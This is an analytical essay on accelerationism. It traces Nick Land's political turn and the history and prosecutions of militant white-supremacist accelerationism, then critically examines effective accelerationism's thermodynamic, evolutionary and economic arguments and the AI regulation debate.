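One of several explanations for Land's turn is the dot-com crash. The Nasdaq index, made up mostly of technology shares, lost more than three-quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, and someone who had expected markets to accelerate out of control needed to explain why they had not. The dates fit, but Land also had a breakdown in those years, so the reason could as easily be personal.

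Land's writing gives better evidence for the influence of the 2008 bank rescues. *The Dark Enlightenment* argues that governments make things worse when they soften the consequences of failure, for "major corporations no less than for struggling individuals". A libertarian could have made the same argument, but Land had decided that no electorate would ever vote to end such help.

Others see less of a change in Land. Prospect's *Nick Land, the Alt-writer* stresses that he already loathed human rights and universal values at Warwick. Xenogothic's *Make the Dark Enlightenment Great Again…?* (2020) connects the essay with older critics of the Enlightenment, who held that the Nazis' embrace of modern technology had fed the barbarism they claimed to oppose. It finds the same concern in Land's work of the 1990s. But Ray Brassier, who co-edited that work, told the Guardian in 2017 that Land had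 gone from announcing the death of politics to "completely old-fashioned, standard reactionary stuff".

Shanghai probably mattered most. Land wrote a guide to its World Expo in 2010, when the city was adding metro lines and towers faster than any Western city could, and in *The Dark Enlightenment* he names it among the places where anyone can walk safely at night. He was still living there in the spring of 2022, when the authorities confined some 25 million residents to their homes for about two months to stop COVID-19. The residents had no vote on the lockdown, and most could not leave while it lasted.

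## How is white-supremacist accelerationism related to the rest?

Land and Yarvin want to replace democracy with a state that investors own, while militant accelerationists want to bring the state down altogether. The militants believe that liberalism, immigration and racial mixing have ruined Western societies beyond repair, so they consider voting and campaigning a waste of time. They want to use violence to make society collapse so that the white survivors can build a state of their own.

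Many researchers use a wider definition. Kriner's *An Introduction to Militant Accelerationism* describes a set of tactics for aggravating social divisions, often violently, to hasten collapse. People with any goal could adopt these tactics, but in practice few outside the far right do. *Behind the Skull Mask* (Kriner, Barbarossa and colleagues, 2024) classifies the vast majority of the people observed as neofascists or white supremacists, and describes anarchists as "curiously resistant" to attempts to recruit them.

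Militant accelerationists welcome disorder whichever political side causes it. In *Accelerationism*, an article for Vox, the journalist Zack Beauchamp (2019) found them advising one another to vote for the most extreme candidate on either side. One was pleased by the rise of Bernie Sanders, a Jewish socialist, because he expected Sanders's welfare plans to bankrupt the American government.

### From *Siege* to Christchurch

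In the 1960s George Lincoln Rockwell tried to turn the American Nazi Party into a normal political force, with marches and a rally on the National Mall. He had almost no success, and in 1967 a former member killed him. Joseph Tommasi, a younger Nazi, concluded that the public would never support the movement. In the 1970s he founded a group that openly favoured terror and spoke of "heightening the contradictions".

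James Mason, an associate of Tommasi's, developed the idea in the newsletter *Siege* between 1980 and 1986. He thought Rockwell's failure proved that any lawful strategy would fail. He admired and corresponded with Charles Manson, whose followers had committed a series of murders in California in 1969. Mason wanted individuals to kill without belonging to an organisation that the police could break up, and he expected that enough such killings would set off a white uprising.

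Few people read Mason until users of the web forum Iron March took up his work. The forum ran from 2011 to 2017 and attracted young fascists from many countries who felt cut off from existing groups. Kriner and colleagues describe how members who lived near one another began to meet and form organisations, including National Action in Britain and the Atomwaffen Division in the United States. Members of Atomwaffen (German for "atomic weapons") tracked Mason down in 2017 and got his approval to promote his work.

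Most white nationalists in America at the time belonged to the alt-right, a loose online movement that hoped to win mass support and saw Donald Trump as its chance. The Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), a civil-rights group that monitors extremists, describes the Iron March circle as a small community that the alt-right crowded out (*White Nationalists Increasingly Embrace Political Violence*, 2021). In August 2017 the alt-right held a large rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, where a white nationalist drove his car into counter-protesters and killed Heather Heyer. Social media companies then banned many of the movement's leaders. They looked for a new approach, but no unifying idea or figure seemed to emerge, according to SPLC's *'There Is No Political Solution'* (2020). Beauchamp thinks the accelerationists gained from the alt-right's failure.

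He connects at least five killings to Atomwaffen between 2017 and late 2019. One victim was Blaze Bernstein, a 19-year-old gay Jewish student. Samuel Woodward, an Atomwaffen member and former schoolmate of Bernstein's, stabbed him to death in January 2018. A California court sentenced Woodward to life in prison in 2024.

On 15 March 2019 an Australian gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. In a section of his manifesto on "Destabilization and Accelerationism", he argued that comfort and stability stand in the way of revolution. Heidi Beirich, then at the SPLC, told Beauchamp that Atomwaffen had been fairly insular, but that this manifesto carried the idea to almost everyone on the radical right. Within five months, gunmen who praised the Christchurch attacker had killed one person at a synagogue in Poway, California, and 23 at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas. In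 May 2022 an 18-year-old killed ten people at a supermarket in a Black neighbourhood of Buffalo, New York. GNET (2022), a research network based at King's College London, attributed that attack mainly to the Great Replacement, the conspiracy theory that non-white immigrants are being brought in to replace white populations.

Beauchamp warns against blaming white-supremacist accelerationism for all of these killings. He finds little of it in the El Paso gunman's text, and some of the attackers might have killed without it.

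### Does the violence feed on itself?

Kriner writes that militant accelerationists hope to start "a runaway feedback loop of social conflict". Such a loop runs away only if its multiplier stays above 1. Suppose each attack inspires 0.8 others on average. A hundred attacks would lead to 80 more, then 64, then about 51, and the series would die out after

100/(1 − 0.8) = 500 attacks in all.

Christchurch clearly inspired imitators, but such attacks have come in waves that fade, which suggests that each one inspires fewer than one more on average. The attackers have had even less success in provoking governments to overreact and the public to rise up. The Poway gunman wrote that he had used a gun, like the Christchurch attacker, so that the American government would confiscate weapons and start a civil war, but Congress did not confiscate any. New Zealand banned most semi-automatic weapons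 within a month of the Christchurch attack, by 119 votes to 1, and owners handed in more than 50,000 guns without an uprising.

The attacks can kill many people even if the strategy fails completely. In the example with a multiplier of 0.8, each original attack leads to four others before the series ends.

### Prosecutions, bans and attacks in 2025 and 2026

After Iron March closed, much of this activity moved to the messaging service Telegram. *Terrorwave* (Molloy, 2023) describes "Terrorgram", a network of neo-Nazi channels there that glorifies far-right killers and calls for more attacks. The United States put the Terrorgram Collective, a group within the network, on a terrorist list in January 2025, and Australia banned it that June. In December 2025 Spanish police broke up a cell linked to The Base, another accelerationist group. In April 2026 a Danish court convicted Jérémy Meilhac,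 a Danish-French man, over his links to Terrorgram, according to GNET's *Posts tagged with 'Accelerationism'*.

Britain banned the Maniac Murder Cult in July 2025. In May 2026, a federal judge in Brooklyn sentenced its leader, Michail Chkhikvishvili, a 22-year-old Georgian, to 15 years in prison. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Neo-Nazi leader gets 15 years for recruiting violent attacks* (2026), he admitted soliciting hate crimes and distributing instructions for weapons. Prosecutors said he had tried to have Jewish children in Brooklyn poisoned, but the man he was instructing worked for the FBI.

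Others did carry out attacks. dpa-AFX's *Neo-Nazi Cult Leader Jailed For Planning Mass Attack In New York* reports that a 17-year-old who killed a student at a Nashville school in January 2025 mentioned Chkhikvishvili in his manifesto. A manifesto attributed to an attacker who stabbed five people outside a Turkish mosque in August 2024 also mentioned him. The Jerusalem Post's *'Commander Butcher' sentenced to 15 years in prison* lists accelerationism among the group's goals, but also quotes its leader boasting about how many people it had killed. Some recruits may care more about the killing than about any collapse it is supposed to cause.

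In July 2026 a British court sentenced Alfie Coleman, a 22-year-old neo-Nazi, to thirteen and a half years for preparing terrorist acts, including a mass shooting (The Yeshiva World, *NEO-NAZI SENTENCED*, 2026). Two teenagers attacked the Islamic Center of San Diego in May 2026, and GNET included its study of their manifesto among its articles on accelerationism.

In 2019, two weeks after the Christchurch attack, Regan Prater burned down a building at the Highlander Center, a Tennessee institution with ties to the civil rights movement. He painted a symbol there that also appeared on the Christchurch attacker's rifle. In October 2026 an American judge sentenced him to 210 months in prison. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Tennessee Man Sentenced to Over 17 Years in Prison for Arson*, he also admitted sending a list of supposed Israeli government affiliates to someone he believed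 belonged to Hezbollah, the Lebanese Islamist movement.

It makes some sense for a white supremacist to help Islamists if he welcomes any blow against the existing order. GNET found that some militant accelerationists similarly sided with the Islamic Republic during the Iran war of 2026, though not all of them sincerely. In November it reported that neo-Nazi accelerationists were copying "Active Clubs", white-supremacist groups that combine fitness and combat sports with local activism.

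### Did the doctrine come from Nick Land?

Land cannot be the source of the doctrine, because Mason published the last issue of *Siege* in 1986, the year before Land began teaching at Warwick. The violence is also older than the label. In the essay that QOSHE reposted, Vincent Le cites the Order, an American group that tried to start a race war in the 1980s, and the neo-Nazi who set off nail bombs in London in 1999.

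The movement also has its own philosophers. Kriner traces much of its thinking to Julius Evola (d. 1974), an Italian who combined fascism with a belief in cyclical time. Evola's followers believe humanity is living through the Kali Yuga, an age of corruption in Hindu doctrine. They expect an apocalyptic war to end it and restore a racially pure caste society, and they think violence can bring that war closer. In the English translation of *Revolt Against the Modern World*, Evola writes of a "path of acceleration", which means using the most destructive processes of the modern age for one's own liberation. CTEC, a terrorism research centre at Middlebury, has also found parallels between Iron March and the French writer Guillaume Faye, whose "archeofuturism" reappears in far-right accelerationist circles.

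Beauchamp concludes that the word "accelerationism" itself most likely reached American racists through the alt-right's contact with neoreactionaries. He found no meaningful use of the word in their circles before the alt-right discovered Land's *The Dark Enlightenment*. Neoreactionaries and the alt-right used the same websites and shared a belief in inherited human hierarchies. One member of an alt-right site wrote that his openness to "Hitlerism" began with the Dark Enlightenment.

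The SPLC's account complicates his argument, because Iron March opened a year before Land published that essay and its members stood apart from the alt-right. But disappointed alt-right supporters joined the accelerationists after Charlottesville and could have brought the word with them. Kriner and colleagues say violent extremists began to merge their views with philosophical accelerationism much earlier, in the mid-2000s. That is hard to accept, since Noys revived the word only in 2008 and few people were reading Land at the time.

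The most direct connection is through the Order of Nine Angles, a Satanist and neo-Nazi network that began in Britain and encourages its members to infiltrate other groups. Kriner says the network took control of Atomwaffen in 2017. In a post on his blog Xenosystems, Land called the network's writings "highly-recommended", though he added that he was uncomfortable with soliciting belief. The post shows that Land was willing to recommend a violent movement's literature, but since he was the one reading its texts, it isn't evidence that he influenced the movement.

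Land's aims are also opposed to those of militant accelerationists, who want to save a race from the kind of dissolution he welcomes. In *The Dark Enlightenment* he wrote that any viable "ethno-supremacist politics" disappears "into a logical abyss", and in 2017 he told The Atlantic that the alt-right was populist and in significant ways anti-capitalist. Xenogothic (2019) quotes another writer who calls the militants' violence a "macho-humanist *reaction*" to the process that Land's group at Warwick described.

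Xenogothic still accepts white-supremacist killers as one kind of accelerationist, much as a communist has to accept that Stalinism was a kind of communism. Whitaker disagrees in *Acceleration How?*, arguing that a real accelerationist needs a theory of where history is going, and that the killers have only borrowed an impressive word for acts they already wanted to commit. He is probably right about the borrowing, but Evola's followers do have a theory of history, although it is a bad one that has no evidence behind it and owes nothing to Land.

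### Treating every accelerationist as one enemy

When Australia raised its terrorism threat level in August 2024, the head of its security agency named accelerationists among the dangers and defined them as far-right white supremacists. The definition was fair for his purpose, but it is misleading when applied to everyone else who uses the word.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Accelerationism and the 'Post-Labor' Dystopia*, published in November 2026, claims that left-wing and right-wing accelerationists both want to replace liberal democracy with "a totalitarian order". It adds that people now describe Silicon Valley's accelerationists as "Tech-Fascists". The article is right about Marx's vote for free trade and about the idea's roots in French philosophy. Neoreactionaries and militant accelerationists do both reject liberal democracy.

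Left accelerationism does not fit the article's description. Srnicek and Williams defended some secrecy in politics, but a party could put their later demands to voters. Britain's Labour Party did so with the shorter working week in 2019, and accepted its defeat. The article also says that Deleuze and Guattari's circle opposed any regulation of capitalism, although *Anti-Oedipus* contains no such programme. Specialists make similar mistakes. Kriner calls left accelerationism "anti-colonial", though its manifesto barely mentions colonies.

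"Tech-Fascists" is also a misleading label. Shekhovtsov points out in *Worse than Fascism* that fascists glorify a nation or race and persecute people for what they are, whereas the technology magnates he criticises are radical individualists who oppose public oversight. He considers the magnates more dangerous than fascists, but the difference affects what a government can do. Police can arrest a man who plans to attack a mosque, but a company that lobbies against regulation is breaking no law, so its opponents have to win the argument in politics.

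Confusing the variants may strengthen the connection between them. Xenogothic complains that journalists' guides to accelerationism have done more to inspire the alt-right than Deleuze and Guattari ever did, because extremists looking for a quick summary find those articles first. He gives no evidence for this, but it is plausible, because someone who admires the killers and reads in the news that Nick Land inspired them has a new reason to look him up.

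## What does effective accelerationism claim, and does physics support it?

Effective accelerationists want society to grow until it spreads beyond the solar system, unlike militant accelerationists, who want it to collapse. Guillaume Verdon, the Canadian physicist who did most to found effective accelerationism (e/acc), says its values follow from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work. Land took ideas from cybernetics, but he did not offer them as a basis for morality.

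### From Twitter to a chip company

During the COVID-19 lockdowns, Verdon was working on quantum computing at X, Google's lab for experimental projects. He felt watched, and opened an anonymous Twitter account to think in public. He called himself "Beff Jezos", after Amazon's founder, so that people would associate him with Amazon instead of Google. He explained this to John Greer, who was making a documentary with the physicist Steve Hsu, in an interview Hsu released as *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism* (2026).

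Through the account he met other anonymous users who held audio discussions on Twitter. One of them, bayeslord, remembers five or ten people talking at three or four in the morning. They liked to mock effective altruists and people working on AI safety, and a user called Zesty suggested the name "effective acceleration" (a transcript at diyhpl.us, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023)). Verdon announced the movement on Twitter in May 2022. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, he later admitted that the announcement was partly a "shitpost", a post written to provoke. A first explanation appeared around the same time in the newsletter of another user, Swarthy. Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published the fullest early statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, on 10 July.

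Verdon's motive was personal. He says he was once made a nihilist by the thought of heat death, the state physicists expect the universe to reach when it runs out of usable energy. He also wanted to give a more hopeful outlook to friends who had become depressed by predictions that AI would kill everyone. bayeslord had a political motive, which came from a 2019 argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom had asked what a government would need in order to contain an invention that let small groups destroy civilisation, and his answer included intensive surveillance and stronger global governance. bayeslord read this as a recommendation and feared that rich and well-connected people would act on it. Bostrom was describing what would be needed if such an invention appeared, and he did not know whether one ever would.

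The founders' slogans do not reliably reflect their views. In the Hsu interview, Verdon told Greer that he played an extreme character online because Twitter's algorithm rewarded people for agreeing or disagreeing violently. bayeslord insisted in one post that e/acc welcomes work on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people want, though he preferred the term "reliability engineering".

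In December 2023 Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Verdon, partly by comparing recordings of their voices. By then he was running Extropic, which he had co-founded in 2022 to build a new kind of computer chip. Ordinary chips suppress the random jitter that heat causes in their transistors. Extropic's chips use it to draw the random samples that many AI programs need. In July 2026 IO+'s *New computer architecture aims to make AI more energy-efficient* (2026) reported that a design by researchers from Extropic and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested in simulations, could make some AI calculations up to 10,000 times as energy-efficient. In September the company put the gain at more than 100 times for a family of models similar to those behind today's chatbots (Extropic's *Z1T*, 2026). The chips could succeed even if Verdon's moral theory is wrong, because they depend only on the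 behaviour of transistors.

### The argument of the *Notes*

Verdon and bayeslord write in the *Notes* that life emerged through "dissipative adaptation", in which matter rearranges itself to extract energy from its surroundings, which lets it preserve and copy itself. They conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work, such as the energy in petrol. Entropy measures, roughly, how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what we can observe. It rises when petrol burns and the energy spreads out as heat.

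Evolution then becomes a special case, because living things that copy themselves use up free energy faster. Intelligence helps them find more of it by recognising patterns. People also form larger units, such as companies and states, which compete for resources. Capitalism steers resources toward the units that use them best, so Verdon and bayeslord call it a form of intelligence, an idea they credit to Land in a footnote.

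Verdon and bayeslord argue that central control disrupts this process because officials see only part of what is going on, rely on crude models and prefer uniformity, which is easier to manage. They expect many competing companies to discover useful things faster, and therefore recommend following the "will of the universe" and helping the process along. They have no particular loyalty to the human body as the carrier of intelligence, which raises the separate question of whether people should stay in charge.

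To measure progress, Verdon uses the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to classify civilisations by the power they use. In a later version by the American astronomer Carl Sagan, a civilisation that uses *P* watts has the rating

*K* = (log₁₀ *P* − 6)/10

A Type I civilisation uses 10¹⁶ watts, a fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Type II uses 10²⁶ watts, somewhat less than the sun's output, and Type III uses 10³⁶ watts, roughly a galaxy's output. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, so its rating is 0.73. If energy use grew by 2 percent a year, we would reach Type I in a little over 300 years. Verdon advises young people to choose work that moves civilisation up this scale as fast as possible.

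The case against central control does not depend on the rest of the argument. It could be right even if thermodynamics does not favour intelligent civilisations, so the two claims need separate tests.

### What Crooks's relation compares

The physics goes back to a result that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in the late 1990s. The *Notes* cite it as the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", a name that conflates several different results.

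Suppose a small system, such as a molecule in water, goes through some process and releases an amount of heat *Q* into its surroundings. Now imagine a film of the process running backwards, with every velocity reversed and any outside force applied in reverse order. Crooks's relation gives the odds of the first against the second:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = exp(*Q*/*kT*)

Here exp(*x*) means 2.718 to the power *x*, *T* is the temperature, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature *kT* is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, close to the energy of a molecule's random jostling. If the process releases 10 *kT*, it is about 22,000 times, or exp(10) times, more likely than its exact reverse.

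For everyday objects, the odds against reversal become enormous. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a critique of e/acc on the web forum LessWrong, uses billiards as an example. A ball weighing 170 grams and rolling at 2 metres a second has 0.34 joules of energy, or about 8 × 10¹⁹ *kT*. Friction turns all of it into heat as the ball stops. Crooks's relation allows the cloth to give the heat back and set the ball rolling again, but the chance is so small that nobody will ever see it happen.

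This relation explains why processes that release a lot of heat rarely reverse. It compares a path only with its own reverse, so it does not show which of two different processes will happen. For example, the ball may be certain to stay where it stopped, but the relation does not predict where the player will aim.

### Dissipative adaptation

The physicist Jeremy England and his colleagues tried to use Crooks's relation to compare different outcomes. Their proposed mechanism resembles a ball in a shallow hollow on a shaken tray. A well-timed shake gives the ball enough energy to cross a ridge into the next hollow. Friction then uses up that energy, so the ball cannot easily return. Matter driven by an outside energy source may similarly drift through arrangements that absorb energy well from that particular source, as can happen when their natural rhythm matches the source's.

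Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, start by asking whether a system in state A is likelier to end up in state B or state C. Dividing Crooks's relation for one change by the same relation for the other gives

P(A→B)/P(A→C) = [P(B→A)/P(C→A)] × exp((*Q*_B − *Q*_C)/*kT*)

where P(B→A) and P(C→A) are the chances of the reverse processes, and *Q*_B and *Q*_C are the heat that each change releases. The last factor favours whichever outcome gives off more heat. Suppose the change to B releases 10 *kT* and the change to C releases 2 *kT*. The last factor is exp(8), or about 3,000, in favour of B. But if the return from B is 10,000 times less likely than the return from C, because a high barrier stands in the way, C is still more than three times as likely as B.

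Real outcomes cover many microscopic arrangements, so Perunov and colleagues add two terms. A state is more likely if it contains more arrangements, and less likely if the heat released on the way there varies a lot from one occasion to the next. High average dissipation is therefore not enough to make an outcome likely. They find a tendency toward states that form through high and reliable dissipation "all things being equal", meaning that the other terms in the formula are the same.

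To show the effect, they describe a particle in the middle of three positions. An outside force raises and lowers the energy of the left-hand position and of the barrier in front of it. The particle moves left more often than right, and it releases heat when it moves left. But they had to choose the driving force so that return trips from the two sides were equally likely. They admit that finding the return chances in a real system would require knowing all its possible transitions, in which case "we may as well run a fully-detailed microscopic simulation".

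Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, is sympathetic to the theory but raises the same difficulty, which he credits to an anonymous referee. A path that absorbs work is more likely than its own reverse, but not necessarily more likely than a different route from the same starting point. He also cites a simulation of a toy chemical reaction by England and two co-workers, in which the system absorbed energy and ended up in states that absorbed it less well than earlier ones. This counts directly against the claim in the *Notes* that matter gets steadily better at capturing energy.

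### Trees, planets and black holes

The LessWrong critique accepts England's mathematics and examines what it predicts about life. Its example is a tree on a patch of soil, surrounded by a force field that only radiation can cross. The leaves catch sunlight and store some of the energy as sugar, which the tree later burns, so the energy ends up as heat. Without the tree, the same sunlight would warm the soil directly and produce roughly the same amount of entropy. The tree gets useful work out of the light but barely changes the total entropy produced, and because it is sealed off alone, it will eventually die and rot.

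A dark forest absorbs more sunlight than pale sand, as a defender might point out, but a lifeless field of black lava absorbs about as much as the forest.

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* also compares the Earth with Mercury. Mercury receives between 4.6 and 10.6 times as much sunlight per square metre, depending on its position in its orbit, but its radius is only 0.38 times the Earth's. Since 0.38² is about 0.14, it receives between two-thirds and one and a half times as much sunlight in total. It turns this energy into heat about as well as the Earth does, but it has no life. This doesn't refute England's equation, because the equation assumes "all things being equal" and the two planets differ in materials and temperature. But the example shows how much depends on that assumption. Scientists still have to study a planet's chemistry to find out whether life can start there.

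More entropy also doesn't mean more intelligence. Most of the entropy inside the observable universe belongs to black holes. In the critique's comparison, dropping matter into a black hole the size of a collapsed star always produces more entropy than feeding it to bacteria. A forest fire releases in days the energy that trees stored over decades.

Early in the *Notes*, Verdon and bayeslord say the universe favours turning free energy into entropy, but later they praise civilisations that turn it into "utility", which seems to be what they want. These are different goals, since a bonfire produces plenty of entropy but almost no utility. Extropic exists because people care about what they get for their energy. A chip that does the same calculation with a hundredth of the electricity produces a hundredth of the entropy, and its customers will consider that an improvement. Verdon can reply that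 cheaper computing will lead people to do so much more of it that they use more energy in the end. Perhaps it will, but people would still want the chip for its calculations.

Thermodynamics permits life and intelligence, and England's work may help to explain how order first appears in matter driven by an outside source of energy. But nobody has derived from it a general tendency toward larger economies or smarter machines.

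### Fisher's theorem and the value of variety

In the *Notes*, Verdon and bayeslord also rely on Ronald Fisher, a British statistician and biologist. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, from 1930, links the speed of adaptation to variety. Put simply, when some types in a population leave more offspring than others, selection raises average fitness in proportion to how much fitness varies. For types that breed true, the rise in one generation is

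change in mean fitness = variance of fitness / mean fitness

If a population has two equally common types, one leaving 1.0 offspring per individual and the other 1.2, its mean fitness is 1.1 and the variance is 0.01. The mean should therefore rise by 0.01/1.1, or about 0.009, in one generation. Counting offspring gives the same result. A hundred of each type leave 100 and 120 offspring, so the fitter type now makes up 54.5 percent of the population and mean fitness is about 1.109. If the two types had started at 0.9 and 1.3, the mean would have risen from 1.1 to about 1.136, an increase four times as large.

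Verdon applies this to companies, cultures and laws. He says that if you want to go fast, you have to "embrace variance", and that people who want control will try to remove it. Markets work somewhat like this. Most start-ups fail, but the few that succeed grow quickly and attract imitators, and if every company did the same thing, people would learn little about what works.

However, the theorem supports a narrower claim than Verdon makes. Selection uses up the variety it depends on. In the first example, the fitter type makes up about 97 percent of the population after twenty generations, and mean fitness cannot pass 1.2 unless a new type appears. New variety has to come from somewhere else, such as mutation or invention. That helps the case for letting new companies enter a market, but the theorem does not determine how many experiments are worth running.

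Fitness also measures reproduction, not welfare. If the two types are strains of bacteria in a hospital ward, a rise in their average fitness is bad for the patients. Cigarettes spread around the world in the twentieth century because people who smoked them kept buying more. A market in which the fastest-growing companies win will adapt quickly to whatever makes companies grow, which may not be good for people.

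The theorem also assumes that different types exist side by side, so some can replace others. A gamble that everybody takes together works differently. Suppose that each decade an economy's wealth is equally likely to multiply by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average multiplier is 1.05, but one good and one bad decade together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so over time the economy will almost certainly shrink. If a hundred regions took the same gamble independently and pooled the results after each decade, they could expect close to 5 percent growth per decade.

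Hsu put a version of this objection to Verdon in 2026, saying that cautious people would accept variety as long as it did not include disaster for human beings. Verdon replied that nobody can make that trade, because breakthroughs come from the same extremes as disasters. Drug testing shows that this is too strong. Companies test thousands of compounds, and most fail in a laboratory or in a trial with a few dozen volunteers. Regulators allow a lot of variety while a failure would harm few people, and much less once millions are taking the drug. When a drug works, people also die because of the delay. How far this method can work for AI depends on whether AI failures would stay small, which is part of the dispute over faster development.

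Verdon's own example was the pandemic. He said in 2023 that China had made one early bet on shutting everything down, while American states tried different policies and found the best balance sooner. China did keep its restrictions too long, as the Shanghai lockdown showed. But more than a million Americans died of COVID-19, so it is hard to call the American result the best available. The most successful experiment was the vaccine program, in which the American government supported six candidates based on three technologies because it did not know which would work. In that case, a central government set the goal and paid for several approaches to it.

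### From what happens to what we should want

In 1740 the Scottish philosopher David Hume remarked that writers on morality tend to move from statements about what *is* to what *ought* to be without explaining how. Even if the physics in the *Notes* were correct and the universe did favour civilisations that use more energy, it would not follow that anyone should help. The LessWrong critique points out that nature also favoured the deaths of many infants, and people have worked hard to prevent them. A reader made the same point in a comment under the *Notes*, with a story about a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the "will of the universe" is for her nutrients to return to the soil.

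Like other accelerationists, e/acc's founders mix a forecast with advice. Nobody falling out of an aeroplane has to decide whether to obey gravity, but if people can choose to slow technology down, the pull of thermodynamics is weak enough for them to ask whether they want to follow it.

Verdon has since given better answers than the appeal to the universe's will. In 2026 he told Hsu that he wanted an alternative to the view, common among effective altruists, that pleasure is good and suffering is bad. He thinks pain is an unreliable signal that an organism's survival is at risk. He argues that people who pursue pleasure for its own sake end up with slot machines and drugs, so it is better to aim directly at persistence, which the signal is supposed to track. Physicists can also measure persistence and energy capture, but not suffering.

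Verdon is right that pleasure can mislead, but being easy to measure does not make something valuable. His account of pain describes where it came from, and people can care about it for other reasons. A dying patient may ask for morphine to relieve her pain, knowing that it will not save her. Verdon seems to agree in practice. In the same interview, he said that suffering is not "an objective thing" in physics, but he also wants to avoid "unnecessary suffering" on the way to the future, and he defends AI by saying that it will lengthen lives and improve their quality.

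His other answer, summed up in the slogan "accelerate or die", is that environments change and competitors improve, so anyone who stands still will eventually disappear. This avoids Hume's objection by adding a premise most people accept, that they want themselves, their families or their culture to survive. The "ought" then applies to anyone who wants that, without relying on a will of the universe.

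This is the best argument for e/acc's values, but it turns the question back into one of fact. Slower societies have often lost to faster ones, as when European armies with industrial weapons conquered much of the world. Yet Verdon also claims that accelerationists have an evolutionary advantage in passing on their genes, and the Amish are a problem for that claim. They restrict cars, mains electricity and schooling beyond the age of about 14, and their numbers in North America have doubled roughly every twenty years, to about 400,000. Verdon could answer that they live under the protection of a technologically advanced state. If so, only some people have to accelerate. The argument also doesn't specify what has to survive. Readers who want human beings to persist will draw different conclusions from those who would be satisfied with machines that remember us.

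A more modest defence would treat energy use as a rough guide to human welfare and drop the claim that it is good in itself. It is a good guide in poor countries, where electricity brings refrigeration, clean water and light to study by, but a bad one in rich countries. Americans use more than twice as much energy per head as Italians and die several years younger on average. Someone who cares about welfare would therefore want growth in Kenya more than growth in Texas. The Kardashev scale doesn't capture this distinction because it measures only total power use.

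### Could anyone steer the whole economy?

The strongest argument in the *Notes* does not depend on thermodynamics. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is spread among millions of people, who each know something about a particular place, customer or machine. Much of it changes daily, and people could not write some of it down even if an official asked. Prices let them use one another's knowledge without collecting it. When frost damages Brazil's coffee crop, for example, the price rises and buyers use less coffee without needing to know about the frost.

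Verdon and bayeslord extend this to technology. They add that information gets worse as it passes up a hierarchy, that simple models cannot predict a chaotic system, and that one corrupt person at the top can ruin everything below. Verdon said in 2026 that a single planner, however clever, can try only a limited number of things, whereas a market can explore many directions at once.

History largely supports effective accelerationists' case against central planning. Soviet planners set targets for millions of goods and constantly struggled with shortages. Chile's Project Cybersyn could report on production but not plan it. Nobody knows a new technology's best uses in advance, so a ministry that had to approve each use would probably reject some of the best.

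But Hayek was arguing against officials directing production, not against all rules. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he wrote that a ban on certain poisonous substances is fully compatible with competition. Prices leave out harm to people outside the sale. From the 1920s oil companies added lead to petrol to make engines run smoothly, and it damaged children's brains. Drivers did not pay for that damage. American regulators began to limit the lead in the 1970s, and in the 1980s they let refineries trade their allowances, so that each could use its own knowledge of the cheapest way to comply. The amount of lead in American children's blood has since fallen by more than 90 percent, largely because of these limits.

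Verdon has moved some way toward this view. He told Hsu's colleagues that he used to favour pure decentralisation and now thinks a balance is important. He argues that because only a few bits of information can reach the top, only a few bits of control should come back down. His example is the Federal Reserve, which sets one interest rate and leaves the rest to companies. A limit on lead would meet this standard, and a rule that AI companies must report serious accidents might too. He accepts that some regulation of AI may be justified, but he thinks that nothing proposed so far has the right scope and that there should be no regulation until people understand how the technology works.

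Our inability to predict the future is a weak reason for choosing no rules over a few simple ones. bayeslord called it "laughable" to think that anyone can write rules to steer civilisation for thousands of years. If the system is too complex for that, it is also too complex for anyone to be confident that an unregulated market will turn out well. Dispersed knowledge helps when somebody has the relevant knowledge, but when a company trains a new kind of AI system, it may be that no customer or engineer knows what it will do.

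Verdon's worry about corruption is more convincing. He argues that if one company or government had far more powerful AI than everyone else, it could predict and manipulate people, and it would attract those who want power. A mistake or takeover there would affect everybody. He wants people to own their AI systems, supports models that anyone can download, and has proposed a constitutional right to computing power, modelled on the American right to bear arms.

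Markets do not necessarily decentralise AI. Training the most powerful models takes huge numbers of expensive chips, so Srnicek expects a few companies to dominate. A government that wanted to spread AI widely might have to break up companies or pay for public data centres. Even a right to computing power needs a court to enforce it. Decentralising AI can therefore conflict with leaving the market alone, and Verdon does not say which should take priority.

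He also agrees with Hsu that slowing AI would require control over the whole planet, down to "every person in a basement". That is an exaggeration at present, because the largest models come from data centres that use as much electricity as a town and are hard to hide. Inspecting those would be much less intrusive than searching homes. But inspection would become harder if powerful models needed less computing, and chips that use a hundredth of the energy would help to reduce that need.

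Verdon has accepted one kind of central decision, the government's choice of which technology to fund. In July 2026 Extropic (2026) announced a letter of intent with the American Department of Commerce for up to $75 million in public funding to develop its chips and prepare to make them in the United States. The company noted that federal programmes had been the first large customers for integrated circuits in the 1960s. That precedent is reasonable, but it also depended on officials deciding which technology to back.

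## Would faster AI development do more good than harm?

Verdon bases his case for speed on thermodynamics, while the American investor Marc Andreessen bases his on economic history and the lives that AI could save. Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns stakes in many AI companies. In October 2023 he published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which lists Verdon's online alias among its "patron saints".

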